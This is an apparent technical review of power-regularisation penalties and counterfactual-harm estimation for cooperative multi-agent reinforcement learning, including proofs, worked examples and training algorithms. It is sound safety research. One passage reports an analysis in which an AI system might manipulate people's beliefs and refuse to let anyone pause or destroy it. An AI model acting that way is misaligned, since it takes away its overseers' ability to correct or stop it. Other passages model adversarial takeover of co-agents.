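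A designer who doesn't want this can combine the steps differently. In a run of 100 steps with λ = 0.25, the penalty for getting the reward of 20 with five exposed steps is 25 if it uses the sum over steps, 0.25 if it uses the average and 5 if it uses the largest value. The average works for a fault that strikes once at a random moment, since most moments in that run are harmless. It works poorly for an attacker who can wait for one of the five exposed steps. The largest value fits that case, but the agent can't calculate it one step at a time unless its state includes the highest power so far.

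### Applying the penalty in every state

The sum covers only the states that the agents reach while everyone follows the policy. A deviation takes the team to a state outside the sum, where no penalty applies. The task return from that state affects the objective only through the worst-case return at an earlier step, and raising it makes the earlier deviation look less harmful. Li and Dennis point out that if a designer optimises the objective from the starting state alone, the best plan after a deviation is therefore to pursue only output.

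The production team example shows how perverse this is. Suppose the three workers have two hours, λ is 0.6, and the worst anyone can do is stop for an hour. Over a single hour, working separately scores 6 − 2λ = 4.8 and working on the line scores 9 − 9λ = 3.6, so the team should work separately.

Suppose one worker stops during the first hour. If the team planned to keep working separately after such a failure, the two-hour output would be 4 + 6 = 10 instead of 12, so the worker's power at the start is 2. If the team planned to form a line after the failure, the output would be 4 + 9 = 13, which is more than if nobody had failed, so the worker's power at the start is zero. At the start, the plan to form a line scores 10.8 and the plan to stay separate scores 9.6. Under the higher-scoring plan, the workers stay separate unless one of them fails, and then they depend on the worker who failed.

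Li and Dennis describe this as gaining trust in co-players that may be adversarial. It happens because the model allows for only one deviation, so a co-player that has already deviated looks safe. To remedy this, they apply the objective in every state, including those that only a deviation can reach. With this change, the team compares 4.8 with 3.6 again after the failure and continues to work separately.

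The plan that scores best from the start is not the one that scores best after the failure. The solution is to work backwards from the last decision, choosing the best action in each state on the assumption that the later choices will stand. Li and Dennis use this order in their proof that equilibria exist. Working in this order brings the objective close to time consistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if its remaining part is still optimal at every stage, given what has happened so far.

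The same difficulty arises when a single agent tries to avoid risk. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) discusses agents that judge a plan by the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. An agent that judges risk only from the start can end up ignoring it later. In the paper's example, the fraction of outcomes that counts rises from 10% at the first decision to 100% at the second, where the agent is simply taking a plain average. Applying the 10% standard afresh at every step avoids this, but the caution compounds, and the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to escape a tiny chance of losing 5. Li and Dennis's objective adds penalties rather than nesting them this way, but a designer who applies any such standard at every step should check how cautious the agents become over a long run.

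### What the penalty favours

An agent can improve its score by adding redundancy, which directly raises the worst-case return. Suppose the production team adds a backup to the line that lowers output by 1 unit an hour and cuts the largest possible loss from 9 to 3. The line with the backup then scores 8 − 3λ. This is higher than the unprotected line's 9 − 9λ once λ is above 1/6, and higher than the 6 − 2λ from separate work for every λ up to 1. Training on output alone would remove the backup because it lowers output.

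Private resources have a similar effect. A worker with a private bench can keep working when somebody else blocks the shared one, but some equipment then stands idle part of the time.

Agents also gain from checking one another's work if they check early enough. If an inspection lowers the line's normal output by half a unit an hour but raises its output after sabotage from 0 to 4, it is worthwhile when λ is above 1/9. An inspection that finds the fault too late to save the batch doesn't improve the worst case, so the agents have no reason to carry it out, even if it would let a manager identify the worker responsible.

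None of this is possible unless the environment offers an alternative. Piazza and colleagues chose test environments that each had several acceptable solutions, and they leave it to the designer to judge whether the resulting performance is good enough. If a job needs two agents to hold the same beam, they can't do it independently, so the penalty either changes nothing or, if λ is large enough, leads them to leave the beam on the ground.

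### Losing useful dependence

The penalty applies in full even when the co-player is reliable, so agents may give up arrangements that are both productive and safe. Specialised work, shared stores and trust in another agent's messages all make agents depend on one another. Jaques and colleagues even rewarded agents for influencing one another because this improved coordination.

The Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust, illustrates how much reward the penalty can make an agent give up. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two hunters who go after a stag together get 5 each, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −5, and one who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. With a partner who always hunts stag, the penalised score for stag is 5 − 10λ. Once λ is above 0.3, hare scores higher, and the agent gives up 3 points every time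 to guard against its partner abandoning the stag, which this partner never does.

The effect is stronger when the partner is less reliable. Without a penalty, an agent should hunt stag if its partner does so at least 70% of the time. The penalty raises that threshold to 0.7/(1 − λ), or 87.5% at λ = 0.2. Both hunters would be better off if they trusted each other, but each one's penalty pushes it towards hare.

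Ganguly and colleagues prove a related result for a different kind of caution. An agent that subtracts a multiple of the variability of its return will cooperate only with a more reliable partner. Their experiments are harder to interpret because "risk-averse" refers to opposite signs of the same parameter in the main text and the appendix. The proof supports the direction of the effect, but the experiments provide little evidence of its size.

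With a weight of 1, cooperation can disappear. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) considers young players who don't know whether the older players they meet are honest. A young player risks losing ℓ only by cooperating. If young players judge each action by the worst type of partner they could meet, every self-interested one defects whenever ℓ is above zero, however many older players are honest.

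But guarding against other players doesn't always reduce output. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) studies players who prepare for limited changes in one another's strategies, and gives examples in which both players' payoffs rise as they become more cautious. In another example, a new bridge in a road network leads drivers to choose routes that slow everyone down. When drivers are cautious, total travel time is much closer to the best possible than it is in the worst ordinary equilibrium.

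*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) finds something similar when several players steer one system towards a target. Players who prepare for the others to do too little put in more effort, and the system ends up closer to the target.

These gains come from games in which ordinary self-interest leaves everyone worse off than they need to be. For a team that shares one reward, the penalty could raise on-policy return only if ordinary training had left the team stuck with a policy worse than its best.

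Using more than one weight can limit the penalty's drawbacks. Piazza and colleagues suggest separate penalties for power through messages and power through actions, so a designer could be strict about unverified messages and more relaxed about shared tools. A designer could also give a lower weight to a co-player that can't reach the network or the controls. The co-player's good record is a weaker reason for a lower weight, because it gives little protection against a takeover.

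### Who pays for power

Li and Dennis subtract the penalty for agent j's power over agent i from i's reward, not j's. This encourages i to make itself less dependent on j but gives j no direct reason to give up power.

That can give the incentive to the wrong agent. Suppose two agents share a reward, and the first decides where to keep the finished goods. A cabinet that only the first agent can open allows an output of 10, while an open shelf allows 9. If the first agent refuses to open the cabinet, all 10 are lost. If the goods are on the shelf, neither agent can do any harm. Under Li and Dennis's objective, the second agent receives a penalty of 10λ when the goods are in the cabinet, but it doesn't choose where they are kept. The first agent receives no penalty, so it chooses the cabinet. If the first agent were penalized for its own power, it would choose the shelf whenever λ was above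 0.1.

Two agents with the same task reward may have different objectives once each subtracts its own penalty. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives a counterexample that shows a similar problem with another form of robustness. Each agent prepares for its own worst case, and their separate choices together are not the best joint action. In a team with a shared reward, the designer could avoid the conflict by subtracting the same total penalty from every agent's reward, so that all the agents have the same objective again.

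Research on side effects usually penalizes the agent that acts. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds the expected future return of others to an agent's own reward, weighted by a "caring coefficient". In one example, an agent finishes using a tool but carries it for the rest of its shift, so nobody else can use it. An agent with a high enough coefficient would make the effort to return it. One version of the reward discourages making others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for making them better off.

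*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) instead penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve randomly generated goals. The theory is that an agent that preserves this ability will also avoid much of the damage its designers didn't think to list.

Both methods penalize the effects of what an agent does. If an agent holds the only key and always opens the door when asked, it would receive no penalty under Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' scheme, but it would receive the full penalty under a measure of possible harm. Their scheme also assesses the effect on others when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects a poor assessment may avoid finishing. They show that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward and future rewards aren't discounted. A penalty on power at every step instead gives agents a reason to stop incurring it as soon as they can.

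Heitzig and Potham also apply the objective to the powerful party, scoring an AI system by how much power people keep. They expect such a system to have good reasons not to disempower anyone. But in their 2025 analysis, they also note that it might manipulate people's beliefs, redistribute power between people, and sometimes refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it.

Which agent to penalize depends partly on which agents the designer trains. Penalizing the agent that could do the harm works only if the designer controls that agent's reward, and an intruder who later takes over the agent will ignore the penalty. If the other agents belong to another company, the designer can still penalize the agent that could be harmed, and this works as long as that agent has another way to do its job.

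## Estimating outcomes that did not happen

To compute a power penalty, the designer has to estimate how much the ego agent would lose if a co-player took its most damaging action. Ordinary training doesn't provide this number, because co-players seldom take that action while following their policies. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two different questions about this loss. One is how much less the ego agent would make on average if the co-player acted differently. The other is whether a particular batch would have survived if the co-player had acted differently, given everything else that happened that day. Data can answer the first question, but the second also requires an assumption about how the two outcomes are related, because only one of them ever occurs.

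### Averages and single cases

One-step adversarial power is a difference between two averages. A designer with a simulator that can reset to state s can estimate it by averaging the ego agent's return over many runs for each of the co-player's actions, and over many runs under the current policy. Random events don't have to match across sets of runs, because the difference between two averages doesn't depend on how the runs are paired. A learned model that predicts the next state and reward can replace the simulator, as long as it is accurate for actions that the co-player rarely takes.

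Taking the minimum over actions can make the estimate too low. If six actions are equally good and each average has a standard error of 1, the lowest of the six estimates will be about 1.27 too low on average, and a co-player that can do no harm will appear to have power. The designer can avoid this by using one set of runs to find the worst action and a fresh set to estimate its return.

Averages are not enough to estimate harm in a single case. Suppose a co-player tries to deliver a part each day by either a north road or a south road, and each road is open on half of all days. Switching from north to south doesn't change the average number of deliveries. But the share of days on which the switch loses a delivery depends on how often both roads are open on the same day.

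| | Roads open on the same days | Roads open independently | Roads open on opposite days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Only north open | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Only south open | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Neither open | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The switch loses a delivery when only the north road is open. This happens on 0%, 25% or 50% of days in these three cases, and any share in between is also possible. The co-player takes only one road a day, so its delivery record shows a 50% success rate for each road in every case, and a longer record would not help tell the cases apart.

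If the co-player has to choose before it knows which roads are open, its power is correctly zero in all three cases, because switching roads without that knowledge gains as many deliveries as it loses. If the co-player can see the roads first, the state should include which ones are open. A co-player that normally goes north then has a power of one delivery whenever only the north road is open. Averaged over all days, its power in the three cases is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, which equals the share of days on which switching does harm. So a designer who computes power from averages will underestimate it if a co-player knows more than the recorded state contains.

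### Harm to a particular person

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm at the level of the single case. They use a structural causal model, in which the outcome is a fixed function y = f(a, x, e) of the action a, the circumstances x and a noise term e that stands for chance and unmeasured traits. To work out what another action would have done, one infers e from what actually happened, changes the action and recalculates the outcome with e unchanged. The harm done by action a, given that it led to outcome y, is

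h(a, x, y) = E[ max{0, U(ā, x, Y*) − U(a, x, y)} | a, x, y ]

Here U is the person's utility, ā is the default action used as the baseline, and Y* is the outcome that ā would have produced. The maximum keeps the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default and sets the rest to zero. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default action's. Average outcomes therefore determine the difference between expected benefit and expected harm, but not the size of either. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate.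 Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40% but kills 10% who would have lived without it. If λ is the weight on harm, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

The 10% figure depends on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died. If it occurred only among those who would have died, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If it occurred only among those who would have recovered, treatment 2 would kill 20% of all patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived. A trial that recorded only survival would give the same results in all three cases, and also for treatment 1.

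The choice of default action matters as much here as it does for the baseline of a power measure. When a passing stranger doesn't treat a patient, Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default and find no harm. When a doctor withholds treatment 1 against the clinical guidelines, they use treatment 1 as the default, and the expected harm is 0.3. Their definition leaves the choice of default to the user.

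### What observed outcomes leave out

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the expected value of a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that occurred. Expected return is factual, and so is a reward model trained on people's ratings of results. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least the same expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove that, for any factual objective, the environment can change so that maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. The proof needs a default action and two others, whose outcomes overlap enough that the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of any other. Maximising expected utility minus λh, where h is the harm, avoids strictly harmful actions in every environment for any positive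 λ.

The proof uses an idea similar to the example of the two roads. In one hypothetical hospital, treatment 1 is harmless and treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived, while in another the treatments' roles are swapped. Each treatment has the same survival rate in both hospitals. A factual objective therefore ranks the treatments the same way in both, and it allows the harmful choice in at least one of them.

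This shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely one is. The argument also applies to anyone who tries to estimate h from survival records, since the records would be the same in both hospitals. The harm penalty works in the proof because the agent has the correct causal model. A power penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because it uses each action's average return, and those averages are the same in both hospitals.

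Penalising variance is a common factual way to make an agent cautious, but it can have odd results. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and refund the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10, however heavily the penalty is weighted. As the weight rises, it chooses smaller multiples and then cancels the investment, because the penalty includes market swings it didn't cause.

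An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone adds the $10 when the penalty weight λ is above about 11.9, and multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is lower. Even with a weight of 10, the assistant could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model of how schizoaffective patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (2016), Crippa and Orsini fitted this model to the published results of five trials. The default action was a dose of zero, and utility was the improvement in a patient's symptoms.

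A harm penalty with λ = 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg a day. Giving up 0.2% of the expected improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

These percentages refer to a very small quantity. The paper's formula and parameters imply that at 19.3 mg, the expected improvement is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. This is why it took a weight of 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg.

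The model also may not measure harm to individual patients. It assumes that a patient's background variation would be the same with and without the drug, so this cancels out and leaves only variation in the drug's effect. Crippa and Orsini worked from trial averages and standard deviations. *Antipsychotics for negative and positive symptoms of schizophrenia*, which uses their method, says its random effects account for differences between studies. If the variances in the aripiprazole model mean the same thing, they measure how much the drug's average effect differs between trials, and the effect could vary much more between patients.

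### A competing definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. It defines an event as harming someone if the event causes that person's utility to be lower than the default. People can disagree about the default, as they do over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition makes this disagreement explicit.

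They also use a more permissive test of causation. An action counts as a cause if some alternative would have led to a different outcome, possibly with other facts held as they actually were. In their example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. A simple comparison finds no harm, because the refugees would have died either way. But if the test holds fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not attacked. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only an action's direct effect and ignoring its effect on what other agents do, but the user has to decide when to do this.

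The definitions give different results for a patient who dies after receiving treatment 1. The patient would also have died untreated, so with no treatment as the default, Richens and colleagues find no harm. But treatment 2 would have worked if the patient was not allergic to it. In that case, with survival as the default utility, Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the patient as harmed, because it covers every action the doctor could have taken.

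This applies to 16% of patients given treatment 1, under the same assumptions about allergy. It also applies to 16% of those given treatment 2, who die of the allergy but would have survived on treatment 1. A penalty on the share of people harmed in this sense would therefore be the same for both treatments, although only treatment 2 kills patients who would have survived without treatment.

Comparing an action with every alternative makes sense for a doctor who can test for the allergy and is expected to choose the best treatment for each patient. But as a training target, this comparison counts withholding a benefit as a harm, as a best-case baseline does. It can also require searching over every alternative action and every set of facts to hold fixed, which is impractical in large environments.

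### Replaying the same chance events

In a simulator, the designer can record the random numbers behind one run and reuse them with a different action. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained simulated vehicles this way. They wanted to constrain collisions, but some vehicles started in positions where a collision was unavoidable. Penalising those collisions makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, so a method that raises the penalty until the agent complies will keep raising it.

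Their solution is to hold the agent responsible only for violations beyond those of a default policy. In their experiments, the default policy was to brake as hard as possible. At each state the agent visited, they ran the default policy for four or five steps under the same random events and used a learned estimate of what would follow after that. They compared this with a simpler constraint on the difference between the agent's expected violations and the default policy's. Each constraint had one version for the severity of violations and another for their probability. The table gives the probability that a trained agent did harm compared with braking.

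| | Rover, severity | Rover, probability | Tractor-trailer, severity | Tractor-trailer, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference | 5% | 3% | 14% | 18% |
| Same random events | 5% | 2% | 11% | 17% |

Two existing methods did worse than the best of these, with harm probabilities of 6% and 9% for the rover and 18% and 20% for the tractor-trailer. Most of the improvement over them came simply from comparing the agent with a default policy. Using the same random events reduced the probability of harm by at most another three percentage points. It clearly improved success in one case, where 99% of rovers reached the goal safely, compared with 89% under the constraint on expected differences. The extra simulation lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer.

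Vaskov and colleagues tested only single agents, with handwritten default policies. In a team, the other agents would react to the default action, so a replay would also have to include their responses.

Replaying random numbers gives an exact answer for the simulator, but the answer can depend on how the programmer wrote the simulator. In the example of the two roads, a programmer could use one random number to open or close both roads together, or a separate number for each. Both programs would give the same averages, but switching roads would do harm on 0% of days in the first and 25% in the second. Someone therefore has to check that the simulator links the two roads as the real world does, because matching its success rates to real data is not enough.

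### Estimating harm from records

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) estimates harm from past records without a simulator. It defines the harm rate of action a as the probability that a gives an individual in state x a worse immediate outcome than a reference action a′ would have. The method subtracts the estimated harm rate, multiplied by a weight β, from each recorded outcome and then trains a policy on the adjusted data.

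Their method requires that nothing missing from the records influenced both the choice of action and its result. If doctors gave a stronger drug to sicker patients and the records didn't show who was sicker, the drug would look worse than it was. This assumption is enough for estimating averages. To get from averages to a harm rate, Li, Wu and Shi also assume that an individual's two possible outcomes have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The harm rate is then

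HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under a, r′ and σ′ are those under a′, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The records can supply everything except ρ.

The effect of ρ can be large. Suppose a is better than a′ by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 31% if ρ = −1, 24% if ρ = 0, 16% if ρ = 0.5 and about 1% if ρ = 0.9. Li, Wu and Shi acknowledge that data can't determine ρ and recommend trying a range of values. They also prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, but they assume that the estimated harm rate approaches the true rate as the amount of data grows, which generally won't happen if ρ is wrong.

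They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments. A policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%, by the method's own measure of harm. Policies trained with the penalty had harm rates between 6.5% and 13%, but their average outcomes were 6% to 19% lower, between 4.901 and 5.701. The treatments in the original records did worse than all of these policies on both counts, with an average outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

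There are two reasons for caution about these harm rates. Li, Wu and Shi evaluated the policies with the same harm estimates they used in training, so an error in those estimates would also affect the test. They also list the unpenalised policy's harm rate as 26.8% at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although the rate depends on ρ in their formula. This makes it hard to tell how sensitive the results are to the value of ρ, the assumption that most needs testing.

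The method counts only harm to the immediate outcome, so it can miss most of a loss that develops later. In the earlier example, where a jammed machine stopped the production line for three hours, the method would count the 9 units lost in the first hour and miss the other 18.

### Bounds when the link is unknown

A designer who can't defend a value of ρ can still calculate upper and lower bounds on harm. If outcomes are either success or failure, the share of individuals for whom the default would have succeeded but action a fails is at most the default's success rate or a's failure rate, whichever is smaller. It is at least the default's success rate minus a's success rate, or zero if that difference is negative. For the two roads, the bounds are 0% and 50%.

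Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in the penalty in place of the unknown harm. This guarantees at least the intended degree of caution, but it can rule out good actions. In the two-treatment example, the upper limit is 20% for both treatments, so each scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, while withholding treatment scores 0.5. When λ is above 1.5, the agent gives neither treatment, even though treatment 1 harms nobody.

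More information about the circumstances can narrow the range. Suppose each road is open 90% of the time in summer and 10% of the time in winter, and the seasons are equally long. Each road is open half the time overall, but in either season a switch loses a delivery on at most 10% of days. The upper limit for the year falls from 50% to 10%, with no assumption about how the two roads are linked.

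A designer may also be able to argue that an action never makes anyone worse off than the default, which would make its harm zero. This might be true of adding a spare part to a store, but not of surgery, because some patients do worse after surgery than they would have without it.

### Assumptions to defend

| Training target | What the designer needs | What the designer must defend |
|---|---|---|
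| One-step power, from a simulator | A simulator that can return to an earlier state | Average results are accurate for every deviation, including rare ones |
| One-step power, from records | Examples of each deviation in comparable states | Nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and its result |
| Individual harm, from a simulator | Random events that can be replayed | The default is suitable, and the simulator links the outcomes of different actions correctly |
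| Individual harm, from records | The same records and a model of how the two outcomes are related | The default, the completeness of the records and the model of the link |
| Upper limit on individual harm | Success rates for both actions | The default and the accuracy of the success rates |

A power penalty only needs a simulator's averages to be accurate, and a designer can test them by making a real co-player deviate under controlled conditions. Records of normal operation are a poor substitute for these tests. The designer also has to justify the choice of state, since a co-player may be able to see something the state leaves out.

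No experiment of that kind can verify the link between an individual's two outcomes, because each individual experiences only one of them. Before training on individual harm, a designer needs grounds other than outcome data for assuming a particular link, such as knowing how an allergy works or why roads close. Without such grounds, the upper limit is the safer target. If the concern is that a co-player could choose when to act, it may be simpler to measure what the co-player can see, add that to the state and estimate power from averages again.

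## Training with the penalty

The power penalty depends on the agents' own policies, so it changes as they learn, unlike an ordinary reward function. It therefore isn't obvious that training has a stable outcome. Li and Dennis use an imaginary game with an occasional adversary to argue that one always exists. They also offer two training algorithms. Sample-based power regularisation (SBPR) adds attacks to the training data, while power regularisation via intrinsic motivation (PRIM) subtracts an estimated penalty at every step.

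### The p-adversarial game

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if agents may choose their actions at random. It assumes that a random mixture of two actions scores the average of what they score separately, and the power penalty breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent stores goods worth 10 on the left or the right, and a co-player that normally leaves them alone could raid one side. The agent scores 10 − 10λ if it always uses the same side, but 10 − 5λ if it picks a side at random, because the co-player then doesn't know where the goods are and a raid on either side takes only 5 on average.

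Li and Dennis avoid this by building the penalty into the game's rules instead of its payoffs. Their p-adversarial game starts from some state s, and with probability p an adversary will intervene once during the run. The game randomly picks an ego agent, a co-player and a timestep, with every timestep equally likely. Only the ego agent receives rewards. If the adversary intervenes, it takes over the co-player at the chosen timestep and picks the action that is worst for the ego agent. The co-player then returns to its policy.

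The adversary is now an ordinary player, and every payoff is an average over random events, so Nash's theorem applies. Li and Dennis state that when p = λ, a policy's expected return in this game equals its penalised score in the original game. If so, an equilibrium of the game with the adversary is also an equilibrium of the original game with the penalty.

### The missing factor of T

The value p = λ doesn't fit an objective that sums power over time. In a run of T steps without discounting, an attack at step t changes nothing before that step, then lowers the ego agent's expected return by the co-player's power in state s_t. Each step has a probability of p/T of being the one attacked. The ego agent's expected return is therefore

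V_i(s) − (p/T) Σ_t E[power(i, j | s_t, π)]

The objective subtracts λ times the same sum, so the two match when p = λT. (If only n steps are left and the attack must fall on one of them, p has to be λn.)

The error is in the last line of the proof. Li and Dennis weight an attack at each step by λ/T, but then treat λ/T times the current power as λ times the current power. They also drop a factor of 1 − λ/T from the later penalties. The theorem would be correct for an objective that subtracted λ times the average power over the remaining steps.

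The correction matters most when λT exceeds 1, because p can then no longer be a probability. In one of the simulated kitchens, a run lasts 105 steps and λ is 0.25, so p would have to be 26.25. The game can represent weights only up to 1/105, or about 0.0095. With p set to the theorem's value of 0.25, it would represent a weight of about 0.0024.

No other value of p makes the game's expected return match the penalized objective. The job described earlier, which pays 20 after five exposed steps, scores −5 under that objective at λ = 0.25. In a five-step game with p = 1, the adversary always strikes and ruins the job, so the expected return is 0. The objective thus rates the job below what it would be worth if an attack were certain.

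The reason becomes clear when the objective is written as a mixture:

(1 − λT) × on-policy return + λT × average return with one attack

In a run of T steps, the on-policy return has a negative weight once λ is above 1/T, which can lead to self-sabotage. The same can happen in a game with a single decision when λ is above 1.

### Existence without the equivalence

An equilibrium still exists for any λ of zero or more, although in a weaker sense than the one Li and Dennis define. Suppose all the policies for later steps are already fixed, and write U_i for agent i's penalised score. Its score in state s is

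E[r + γU_i(s′)] − λ( E[r + γV_i(s′)] − min over a_j of E[r(a_j) + γV_i(s′(a_j))] )

When the later policies are fixed, U_i and V_i have fixed values at each possible next state, so every expectation is linear in the probabilities with which agent i chooses its actions in s. A minimum of linear functions is concave, and here it has a positive sign. The on-policy terms are linear, so the whole score is concave, which means that a mixture never scores below the average of its parts. The stored-goods example shows this, since 10 − 5λ is higher than 10 − 10λ.

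Nash's theorem extends to games in which each player's payoff is continuous and is concave in that player's own probabilities. So an equilibrium choice of actions exists in every state at the last step, then in every state at the step before, and so on back to the start. This argument holds however large λ is, and whether the penalty uses the mean, the total or the largest of several co-players' powers. It requires policies that can depend on how much time is left.

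In the equilibrium this constructs, each agent's choice in each state is the best one given everyone's later choices. Li and Dennis define a power-regularised best response more strictly, as a policy that scores highest among all policies from every state, and such a policy may not exist. Suppose λ is 0.6, and the worst a co-player can do at the start is fail, which would leave the ego agent to choose between two jobs. The risky job returns 9 normally and 0 under attack, while the safe job returns 6 and 4.

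After the failure, the safe job scores 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 and the risky job scores 9 − 0.6 × 9 = 3.6. From the start state, though, planning to take the risky job scores higher, because it makes the failure look less bad. No single plan is best from both states, so under the strict definition this game has no equilibrium.

General results on games with concave payoffs don't cover the penalty. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) allows a player's utility to be something other than a sum of rewards, as long as it is continuous and concave in the player's occupancy measure, which records how often the player takes each action in each state. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) gives a new proof that such games have Nash equilibria. But power depends on what the agents would do in states they never reach, which an occupancy measure doesn't record.

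### SBPR: attacks in the training data

SBPR trains agents in a version of the adversarial game. Each agent has a policy, a value function and, for each co-player, a separate adversarial policy that represents how that co-player would act if it turned hostile. Training repeats the following steps.

1. At the start of a run, pick an ego agent i and a co-player j.
2. At every timestep, replace j's action with the adversary's action with probability λ, regardless of what happened at earlier steps.
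3. Update agent i's policy and value function from the run. No other agent learns from it.
4. Give the adversary one action from a range of states, reward it for lowering agent i's return, and update it.

Li and Dennis make these updates with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. The ego agent receives only its task reward, but it learns to protect itself because attacks in the training data reduce the reward that unprotected policies receive.

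The p-adversarial game that inspired the second step allows at most one attack, while SBPR can attack many times in a run, λT times on average. At λ = 0.25, a run of 105 steps would contain about 26 attacks. If λT is well below 1, two attacks in one run are rare, and the expected loss is close to λ times the summed power. The algorithm's scaling is therefore roughly right for small weights, although the theorem's is not. For large weights, SBPR is less severe than the published objective. The job that scores −5 under that objective is worth about 4.7 under SBPR.

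A similar method for a single agent has firmer theoretical support. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) considers an adversary that replaces the agent's action with probability α at every step. Its algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary by looking one step ahead, and it provably converges to the value of the game. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) studies the same kind of adversary in runs of fixed length, which is closer to Li and Dennis's setting.

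Tessler and colleagues also prove that the best policy in their problem never needs to randomise. That result doesn't carry over to SBPR. In their problem either the agent or the adversary acts at a given step, but in SBPR the ego agent and the hostile co-player act at the same time, so the agent with goods to hide does better by choosing a side at random. Their convergence proof also doesn't cover several agents learning at once with neural networks.

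In simulated robot control, Tessler and colleagues found that training against this adversary improved performance even when nothing disturbed the robot. So some of what an agent learns from attacks may help in ordinary operation, which would offset some of the performance lost to caution.

### PRIM: a penalty at every step

PRIM leaves the run undisturbed and calculates what an attack would have cost. At each timestep it does the following.

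1. Let all the agents act, and add the ego agent's reward to the discounted value of the next state, r + γV_i(s′).
2. Return the simulator to state s, replace the co-player's action with the adversary's, and calculate the same quantity, r_adv + γV_i(s′_adv).
3. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 1 to get an estimate of power.
4. Subtract λ times this estimate from the ego agent's task reward, and continue the run from s′.

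The agents and adversaries then learn with PPO as before. Li and Dennis call the penalty an intrinsic motivation, meaning a reward that the training algorithm adds to the task's reward.

They say that the resulting reward is precisely their objective, but this depends on which value function the algorithm uses to estimate power. The definition of power calls for the expected task return. The pseudocode lists one value function for each agent and trains it on the penalised reward. If a program follows the pseudocode exactly, the value function satisfies

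V_i(s) = (1 − λ) E[r + γV_i(s′)] + λ E[r_adv + γV_i(s′_adv)]

For λ between 0 and 1, this is the expected return when an adversary attacks with probability λ at every step, the setting SBPR simulates. PRIM would then assign the job a value of 4.7 instead of −5. To optimise the published objective, a designer needs one value function trained on task reward to estimate power, and another trained on penalised reward to update the policy.

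Using a single value function also has the advantage that a higher value after a failure can never lower the value at the start, so the plan that is best later is also best from the beginning. In the example with two jobs, the ego agent would plan to take the safe job from either state. A designer who prefers this behaviour can use a single value function, but should read λ as a probability of attack per step, not as the weight on summed power.

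Piazza and colleagues use a simpler penalty for messages. They add λ times the immediate reward that the agent would have received after an adversarial message and action:

r + λr_adv = (1 + λ)r − λ(r − r_adv)

This formula amounts to a larger task reward minus a penalty on the immediate loss. The weight on that loss relative to the task reward is λ/(1 + λ), so setting λ to 0.75 gives a relative weight of about 0.43. The formula can be computed without a value function, but it leaves out delayed harm.

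### Noise, cost and small weights

The algorithms differ mainly in how much data they need when λ is small. Suppose a wrong move by the co-player in some state would make the ego agent lose L. Under SBPR, the agent loses L in a fraction λ of its visits to that state and nothing in the rest. Under PRIM, with accurate estimates, it loses λL on every visit. The average loss is the same, but SBPR's samples have a standard deviation of L√(λ(1 − λ)).

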